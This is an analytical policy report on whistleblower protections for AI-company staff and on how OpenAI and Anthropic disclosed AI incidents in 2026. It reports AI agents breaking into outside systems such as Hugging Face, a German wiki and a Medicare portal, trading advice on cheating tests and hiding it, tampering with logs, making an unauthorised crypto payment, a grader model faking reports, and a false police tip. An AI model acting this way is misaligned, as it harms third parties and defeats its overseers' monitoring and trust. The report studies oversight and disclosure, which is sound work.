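Insiders complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, the Washington Post reported in July 2024. They objected that the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before approaching regulators, and alleged that staff had to give up their right to whistleblower awards. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to impede someone from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up such awards.

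The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it covers a report about a dangerous model only if the report also involves securities law, for example because the company misled investors about the model. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, also reports that the SEC has recently put less emphasis on enforcing the rule.

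### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 builds on California's existing general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. That section protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to someone in authority at the company.

First, it gives employees more violations to report. A large frontier developer must now follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who tells the state that the company skipped a test promised in its framework is therefore reporting a violation of law, and the general law protects that report whatever the employee's job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees can now correct a company's claims about its safety framework, but only to the authorities. If the framework had promised ten days of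 testing, this would probably help the evaluator whose test was shortened more than any provision about catastrophe would.

Second, the California Legislature added a chapter to the Labor Code that protects some employees when they report dangers that break no law.

The chapter covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could include much of the information-security staff, because the chapter counts certain thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. It could also mean only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection under either reading. In the example of the twenty witnesses, if the law protected only four and the other sixteen each still had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 31%, compared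 with 64% if it protected all twenty.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's safety rules, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which has the same threshold as in incident reports (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, and that separate incidents can't be added together. An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but estimating casualties from a model's strange behaviour is largely guesswork.

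Employees can report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The Attorney General also runs a hotline. The list does not include journalists, even in an emergency, and it's unclear whether members of Congress count as a federal authority.

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who reports each month on the investigation and any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must also share the disclosures and their responses with their officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Directors should therefore learn of a complaint even if management would prefer to keep it from them.

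This channel has weaknesses too. The law doesn't stop a company from putting its own lawyers in charge or from trying to work out who sent a report, which may be easy if only a dozen people can use the channel. The institute also found that employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the new chapter protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could lose anonymity and legal protection.

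A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these disclosures, and it must tell covered employees about their rights. Luskin (2025) counts this notice as a step forward, though the article, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is otherwise critical. In court, the law splits the burden of proof as described above. Employees can ask for a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

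The fines for retaliation are small. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act, a hundredth of the maximum for failing to report a critical safety incident. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's sales. A lawsuit could cost the employer far more, but the employee has to bring it.

### Why California narrowed the bill

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 excluded most of these people. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later said he couldn't recall the details, and his office did not identify who had asked for the changes. His staff acknowledged talking with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies.

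Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the drafters wanted to protect the public but took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets. Gandhi said they also thought that protecting too many people would lead to more abuse of the law. Wiener called the bill a "light touch" that balanced safety against innovation, and a bold step because it protected people who report dangers even when no law has been broken.

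The newspaper replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways have long protected workers who report hazards, including contractors, whether or not anyone has broken a law. This comparison weakens the case for excluding contractors. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to restrict who receives a report, as SB 53 does. It is a much weaker reason to exclude contractors, because they already know the secrets and would report to the same Attorney General as employees.

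*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report on which Wiener said he based the bill, called whistleblower protections a key instrument for transparency. According to the newspaper, the experts also recommended covering contractors and third parties.

Employees covered by the chapter can report a catastrophic danger before anything has happened, and any employee can report a violation of SB 53 that has hurt nobody. The newspaper, however, makes the law sound weaker by reporting that employees generally get protection only after someone has been injured or killed, unless they predict a catastrophe. The definition of a critical safety incident does mostly require harm, but it determines which employees the chapter covers, not what they can report.

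### Reports under the EU AI Act

The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects more people. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, managers, volunteers and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Before then, someone reporting an AI developer had to connect the report to another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection.

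The directive covers potential as well as actual breaches, and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules even if it stays within their wording. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If the employer then dismisses or demotes the reporter, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify the decision.

People can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online reporting tool in November 2025. Its staff can use the tool to ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is.

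The directive also protects people who go public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may go public without waiting if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. An engineer in Paris could therefore have a legal right to speak to a newspaper in circumstances where an engineer in San Francisco would not. But the protection works through each member state's employment law, so its strength varies, and the EU can do little to stop a US company from dismissing someone in California.

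### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. One of them, Chris Coons, said the reason for the bill was AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

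The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, whatever its size or the computing power behind its models. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to the public or to national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. It would cover reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and any member of Congress, but not to journalists.

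Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide the case within 180 days, the worker could take it to a jury in federal court. Workers who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights or to force disputes into private arbitration.

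Congress has been slow to act on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But in June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracking page, still showed no action since the bill went to that committee. The same month, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. The standalone bill, like all pending bills, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

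A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override several state laws on AI developers, including the three states' frontier laws. If it did, employees would need to compare the new federal protections with any they had lost in California.

### Two people with the same log

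Suppose a large Californian AI developer is testing an agent on a practice network in December 2026. Without being told to, the agent finds a working password for a city's water-treatment controls. It is about to log in when the test reaches its time limit. A manager files the event as a software bug and tells nobody.

Two people have copies of the log, and both want to tell the authorities. One is a safety researcher on the company's staff, whose job is to assess whether agents stay under control. The other is a self-employed contractor the company hired to test the agents.

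| Law | Does it protect the researcher? | Does it protect the contractor? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably | Probably not |
| Federal law, without the bill | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Very probably | Very probably |
| EU, if both worked in Dublin | Probably | Probably |

In California, the company probably hasn't broken the law by failing to report a near miss, so the researcher would have to rely on the danger provision. An attack on a water system by an unsupervised agent could plausibly injure more than 50 people, and this researcher is almost certainly a covered employee. If the password had opened an engineering firm's design files, the danger provision would not help the researcher. The researcher would have a second argument if the company's framework had promised to investigate events like this one.

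The contractor has the same evidence, but neither the general law nor the new chapter covers contractors. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they are legally an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument. The contractor could instead pass the log to the researcher, who would take the whole risk.

Existing federal law would help them only if they could link the near miss to something else, such as a false statement to investors. Under Grassley's bill, either could argue that filing the event as a bug was a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and could take the log to the Attorney General or a senator.

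In Dublin, they would need to connect the event to the AI Act. The company may not have to report a near miss as a "serious incident", but the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and ignoring the log could breach that duty. If they stayed in California, they could still send the log to the AI Office, but they would have trouble using the directive to save their jobs.

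### Secrets, false alarms and missing context

Companies worry most about leaks of trade secrets and of ways to defeat safeguards. US laws reduce this risk by protecting reports to officials but not to the press. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, and its Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them to other parts of government. Since 2016, federal trade-secrets law has also given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

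That immunity, like the rest of US law, covers only suspected violations, so it doesn't protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. A state office may also be a poor place to keep details that foreign spies would like to steal. Employees can limit the damage by describing what happened and where the records are, without sending the records themselves. The company may still call their report a leak, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such a claim.

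The second worry is false alarms. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. But the SEC offers informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which attracts speculative claims, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. Employees must also reasonably believe what they report to be protected, which excludes people who invent or recklessly repeat accusations. A mistaken confidential report takes some of officials' time and leaves the company with some legal fees, which seems acceptable for the chance to learn of a real escape.

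Another problem with rewards, according to Debevoise, is that the Department of Justice pays for information about corporate crime only if the government didn't already have it, which encourages employees to report outside the company first. The same programme also encourages companies to report quickly, because a company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint and meets other conditions can usually expect to avoid prosecution. Most AI incidents involve no corporate crime, so neither incentive would apply to them.

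The hardest objection to protection is that employees may know only part of what happened. An engineer who sees that somebody has switched off a monitor may not know that another one was watching the same agent. Debevoise advises companies to give whistleblowers the missing context where possible. Supporters of protection can reply that a report gives an official a reason to ask the company about the second monitor, and that the whistleblower doesn't decide the case.

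This reply works only if the official understands the answer and can act on it. The institute doubts that California is ready. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Both need specialist staff. Even so, an official without much expertise could establish that an agent had found the password to a water plant and that nobody had told the city. Deciding whether six days of testing were enough would be much harder, and the official would probably have to rely on experts from the company that stopped the test.

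## Do companies disclose incidents without being forced? The record of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed more than twenty incidents involving their own models. US law seems to have required almost none of these disclosures, which suggests that companies do disclose without being forced. But the dates also matter, because a company has much less choice about admitting to a break-in that the victim has already announced than about reporting something no outsider could have seen.

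### What the law required

The most serious incident was the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, and California officials concluded that it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. It injured nobody, and although some agents had tried to tamper with their logs, the law counts deception only when it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The intrusion involved hundreds of agents, so very little short of a disaster will meet the threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

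OpenAI's two reports to the EU are not good evidence of unforced disclosure, because the AI Act may have required them. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. On 7 September, three days after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI on that incident too. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI may have told the regulator in July and kept the incident from the public for weeks, or it may have reported only in September, possibly after the Reuters story.

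### Who knew what, and when

In the table below, the detection lag runs from the first day of each incident, and the disclosure lag ends with the company's first public statement. Cells are blank where the date is unknown.

| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Outsiders told directly | First made public by | Detection lag | Disclosure lag (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents take over an internal server | 26 June | 5 July | JFrog, the software's maker, 6 July | OpenAI, August | 9 days | 32–52 days |
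| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | May–June | | European Commission | Reuters, 4 September | | |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | | Australian government, September | | | |
| OpenAI: hospital data from a government site | June | | | OpenAI, mid-October | | |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | | OpenAI, mid-October | 67–96 days | 12–45 days |
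| OpenAI: fraudulent reports by an automated grader | 6 October | | | OpenAI, by 16 October | | At most 10 days |
| Anthropic: three intrusions during tests | | Late July | Affected parties | Anthropic, 30 July | | At most 9 days |
| Anthropic: a fourth intrusion | January | August | Affected parties | Anthropic, 9 September | 6–8 months | 9–39 days |
| Anthropic: Claude in a UK government test | | | | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | | |
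| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Police, 7 October | Anthropic, 9 October | 72 days | 11 days |
| Anthropic: 20 US visa applications | | | State Department, October | | | |

Where both lags are known, the company usually took longer to notice the incident than to disclose it after noticing. This suggests that better monitoring would have made most of these incidents public sooner than a stricter disclosure deadline would have. But missing discovery dates may bias the comparison. Usually only the company knows when it discovered an incident, and it has the least reason to publish that date if it waited a long time to disclose the incident.

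### Hugging Face found the intrusion first

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged strange activity in its research systems, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face.

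OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. According to its technical report, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

One day is a very short disclosure lag. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI some credit for it in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, but notes that Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to stay anonymous for long. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a company does when it could keep quiet.

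OpenAI (2026) wrote in the July announcement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the 19 July alert, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion. OpenAI did not mention that its staff had seen earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. Monitoring tools raised further alerts on 27 June and 5 July.

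At the Black Hat security conference on 6 August, OpenAI staff described the May activity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gave the dates of the alerts. The company said in the report that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the message board's significance at the time, and conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

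OpenAI made one prompt disclosure before any outsider was asking questions. On 5 July, its staff found that agents had taken over the administration of an internal server, and the next day they reported the software flaw involved to JFrog, the software's vendor. Security engineers customarily report flaws to the vendor privately so that it can fix them before attackers learn of them. AI developers had no comparable custom for telling anyone that their agents had exploited a flaw without instructions to do so, and the public heard nothing about the takeover for at least a month.

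### The German wiki

DseWiki, a volunteer-edited site about programming, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange advice on cheating in their tests and hiding the cheating.

*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nobody noticed until late August, when the researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. This can't be quite right, because the wiki's moderators were already deleting the agents' pages in June. The moderators may not have known that AI agents were making the pages, although roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

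OpenAI may have noticed in June as well. Von Arx, Byrd and their colleagues, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses came to the site. They inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. This evidence is circumstantial. More directly, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial doesn't address the claim about executives.

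OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" on 5 September, the day after the Reuters story, and conceded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand" (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It did not say when it had learned of the incident. Senator Blumenthal's office asked for that date in a letter four days later (2026). If OpenAI knew by the end of June, it waited at least 67 days to tell the public. If it found out in August, it waited a few weeks at most.

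By the time Reuters published its story, members of Congress had asked about other incidents. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI asking, among other things, how many times its models had accessed the internet from training or test environments without authorisation. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Casar (2026) complained two days later that the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, without describing or counting them. The reply also named no law enforcement or government agency that had received information about the Hugging Face incident.

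OpenAI has a partial defence. It regarded the wiki edits as the same kind of misbehaviour it had already disclosed when it described agents leaving one another messages on an internal server. Anyone can edit a wiki, so its staff may not have thought of the edits as a break-in. But DseWiki, unlike the server, doesn't belong to OpenAI, and its volunteers spent part of June cleaning up after the agents, so they had an obvious claim to be told whose agents these were.

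This is the clearest case against relying on voluntary disclosure. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI knew about an incident that affected outsiders, and Congress asked it directly about similar events, but it did not tell the public until after journalists had reported the incident.

### What made Anthropic look

Anthropic's first disclosures are better evidence that companies will volunteer bad news. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked password or key from one of them to reach a security company's database. In another, a model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. No outsider had publicly connected the incidents with Anthropic, so the company could probably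 have kept quiet.

However, Anthropic found the incidents only because it went looking, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's announcement prompted the search. Staff reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which they thought Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic made its own announcement nine days after OpenAI's.

The search missed the January intrusion, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that the second scan had found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

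In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It blamed the error partly on wanting to disclose quickly. OpenAI similarly explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue and later as a result of its models' misaligned strategies.

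Both companies' first accounts attributed less of the problem to the models' own behaviour than their later accounts did. An early account that the company later corrects is still far more useful than silence. But US law did not require either correction, and readers who saw only the first announcements would have underestimated how serious the incidents were.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed another incident involving Claude. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took actions online that the institute hadn't authorised. Because the institute already had the evidence, Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret on its own.

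In October, Anthropic disclosed milder misbehaviour, in which Claude had filled in forms or worked around restrictions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Among these incidents were the false homicide tip and the 20 visa applications to the State Department. The police had not realised that the tip came from an AI model and would probably never have found out. A purely self-interested company would have kept such an incident to itself, although by October several developers had already disclosed worse ones.

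### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI began publishing its lesser incidents more systematically after the wiki story. On 16 September it released six cases and a procedure for future ones (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation.

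More complex cases will take longer, and OpenAI expects these will generally involve third parties. A victim may need time to fix its systems before the incident becomes public, but this exception means the published time limits apply mainly to incidents that affected nobody outside the company. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework set explicit disclosure standards, and that it hoped to help shape future regulations.

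By 16 October, OpenAI's page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most were from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. She dates the earliest case to January, while Fried and Sabin date it to the previous October. One of the September cases involved uploads in both months, which may explain the difference.

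OpenAI added four cases that week, all from June. It discovered three of them only in August or September. It apparently knew about the fourth sooner, so more of the delay in that case came between discovery and disclosure. In one case, which OpenAI discovered in September, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used it to make a payment. In another, which OpenAI rated "critical", a model got past the access controls on a government statistics site and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An AI model grading the work did not consistently flag the problem.

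The most recent case on the page is more encouraging. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, and the company published the case within ten days. This suggests that OpenAI can roughly keep to its own timetable when it notices a problem promptly and no third party is involved, though one quick disclosure doesn't establish a habit.

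OpenAI did not name the statistics site, which makes its list hard to match with what governments have reported. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, also in June. The government did not hear of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Without the date OpenAI discovered the breach, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was slow to notice it or slow to report it.

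OpenAI has also privately notified many organisations of incidents. It began with cases in which its models might have bypassed someone's security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a third party's site. By 25 September, it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). By 4 October, the number had passed 100, and *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the incidents were increasing the company's legal risk. Each notice may give its recipient grounds for a claim, so sending one is legally riskier than publishing an anonymised summary on a website.

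### A user OpenAI did not report

An older finding concerned a dangerous user rather than a misbehaving model. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees debated what to do and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

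In this case, OpenAI's monitoring identified the account, and the finding reached people with the authority to act on it, who considered whether to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and its leaders judged that the account did not meet that standard. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised rules.

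OpenAI set the standard for reporting users to the police and applied it itself, and no outsider could question the result until people had died. Reporting everyone who writes violent fiction or says alarming things to a chatbot would send the police to many innocent users' homes, and no one knows whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting in February. OpenAI called the police about eight months after its discovery, a far longer lag than any that can be calculated for the disclosure of the agent incidents.

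### What listed companies tell investors

The cases from 2026 involve two developers during a few months of intense publicity. A broader peer-reviewed study compared 307 AI incidents at 21 US-listed companies with the companies' securities filings. It found that the filings specifically identified only four of the incidents (1.3%) within a year.

The figure doesn't mean that the companies broke the law 303 times. Listed companies only have to tell investors about what is material to them, and most AI incidents are too small to affect a large company's value. An incident that costs $5 million to fix is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion a year. The rule on cybersecurity incidents wouldn't normally apply to a chatbot that gives harmful advice. A filing can also warn of a type of risk without naming any event.

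The study is therefore better evidence about securities law than about companies' honesty. Anyone who relies on investor filings to learn about AI incidents will miss nearly all of them. The study also can't measure how many incidents companies hide, because researchers can match filings only to incidents they already know about.

### How voluntary was it?

The case for trusting companies rests on how much they disclosed. OpenAI wrote to more than 100 organisations and published accounts of agents reasoning past their own doubts. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, admitted that its first search had missed an intrusion, and released the full transcript of the incident that worried it most. Much of this was embarrassing, some created legal risk, and outsiders would have struggled to discover most of it.

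Critics can point out that these disclosures followed outside discoveries and scrutiny. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents, which led to OpenAI's announcement, and that announcement prompted Anthropic to search. Anthropic then found the intrusion it had missed when it was preparing for an outside investigation. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misalignment only after Reuters had reported on the wiki. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) says other AI companies "jumped on the bandwagon" after OpenAI's disclosure. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert in July, the public might have learned very little of this in 2026.

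Some of that sequence could have an innocent explanation. Companies can't disclose what they haven't found, and a serious incident at one company gives the others good reason to check their own systems. OpenAI's alert on 19 July also came from its own monitoring, so the company might have discovered the intrusion without Hugging Face's help. This explanation fits Anthropic well, since it disclosed each batch within weeks of finding it, but it fits OpenAI less well, since its staff had seen agents misusing its systems since May and reportedly knew about the wiki before the press did.

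The critics seem to be right that disclosure began only after an outsider had exposed a serious incident. The companies have a good case that they were candid afterwards, since both disclosed much more than the law required, including things they could have hidden. There is little evidence of similar candour before July. Public attention also made disclosure easier, since a company that admitted to an escape in September was joining several others, whereas in June it would have been the first. It is unclear whether companies will keep disclosing this much in a year with less public attention, and OpenAI's procedure is a promise that it can withdraw.

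### Why nobody can count the rest

Nobody knows how many incidents happen, so nobody can work out what share companies disclose, which makes voluntary disclosure harder to judge. The number of disclosed incidents equals the number that happened, multiplied by the share that companies detect and the share of detected incidents that they disclose.

The same published list of 20 incidents could come from a company that has had 50 incidents or one that has had 2,000. The total is 50 if the company detects half of its incidents and discloses 80% of those, and 2,000 if it detects 5% and discloses 20% of those.

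Independent catalogues have the same limitation, because they can include only cases that somebody has documented. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which is useful for studying how agents misbehave, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. Even disclosed incidents are hard to count. OpenAI's 19 cases and its notices to more than 100 organisations must partly overlap, but outsiders can't match them because the published summaries are anonymous.

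Anthropic's second scan gives a rough idea of how much one search can miss, since the first had found three of the four serious intrusions the company now knows about. But Anthropic ran both searches itself, and Claude did much of the reading in the second. Anthropic also reported only whether the scan had found anything similar or worse, which leaves out milder events. It discovered the false homicide tip only on 28 September, almost three weeks after publishing the result.

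A better estimate of the total number of incidents would compare two independent searches, as biologists do when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a company's private list contains 40 incidents, and outside researchers find 10 without seeing the list. If only two of those 10 are on the list, the company has probably detected about a fifth of its incidents, so the total would be around 200. The true figure would probably be higher, because both sides are more likely to find the most conspicuous incidents. To make the comparison, someone independent would need to see the company's whole list, including the incidents it chose not to publish.

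## Do internal channels work for the people who use them?

Employees probably know about some incidents their company hasn't published. Whether a director or regulator hears of them depends partly on whether those employees speak up and how their managers respond. AI companies have released almost no data on this. Researchers know much more about other industries, although most of their work concerns fraud and other clearly illegal conduct.

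### Hotlines, fraud and the SEC's figure

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, analyzes nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US-listed companies, all customers of the hotline provider NAVEX. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. In a 2018 summary of the work, Stubben and Welch wrote that a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation above average had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

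Stubben and Welch's study suggests that companies with busy hotlines tend to be better run, probably because every large company has some misconduct and the number of reports depends heavily on whether employees know about the hotline and trust it. But the study can't rule out that good managers cause both the additional reports and the fewer legal problems. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites the study as evidence that better policies help, but Stubben and Welch measured how many reports companies received, not how good their policies were.

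The finding applies only partly to AI developers. Anthropic also uses NAVEX, so the software is much the same. But a developer is seldom fined or sued when an AI agent escapes from a test, so it could ignore every safety concern its staff raised and still have few fines or lawsuits.

AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. A third of those that had lost money to misconduct said they had uncovered over 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. EQS sells whistleblowing software, and companies cannot know what share of their losses they have failed to find.

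Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposes wrongdoing when a company doesn't deal with it. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17%, more than the media and industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In health care, where a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

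In 82% of the cases where the researchers could identify the employee who spoke up, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed into resigning or given significantly different duties as a result.

The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many stayed hidden or how many companies fixed a problem after an internal complaint. Some outsiders, such as shareholders' lawyers, also have a financial reason to look for fraud, but few make money by finding a model that deceived its testers. Still, the AI incidents of 2026 came to light in a similar way. Hugging Face's security staff, volunteer researchers, journalists and unnamed employees each exposed part of what happened at OpenAI, and no auditor or securities regulator did.

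About three-quarters of the SEC's award recipients in 2021 had first tried to report internally, but this figure doesn't show how well internal channels work because it leaves out employees who never went to the SEC. One company might fix 96 of the problems reported by 100 employees, and the four disappointed employees might go to the SEC. Another might ignore all 100 reports, but have only four employees willing to take the risk of going further. Each company would add four people to the SEC's figure.

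The figure should still reassure executives who fear that legal protection will send everyone straight to the government. At an AI company, however, going to the government after reporting internally is harder, because a researcher with a safety concern often has no broken law to report and no prospect of a whistleblower award. More of the people whom the company ignores may therefore give up.

### Grading the policies

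The Future of Life Institute graded eight AI companies' whistleblowing arrangements in November 2025. It used 29 criteria in five groups and gave marks out of ten.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
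| Investigations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Record-keeping, training and outside checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
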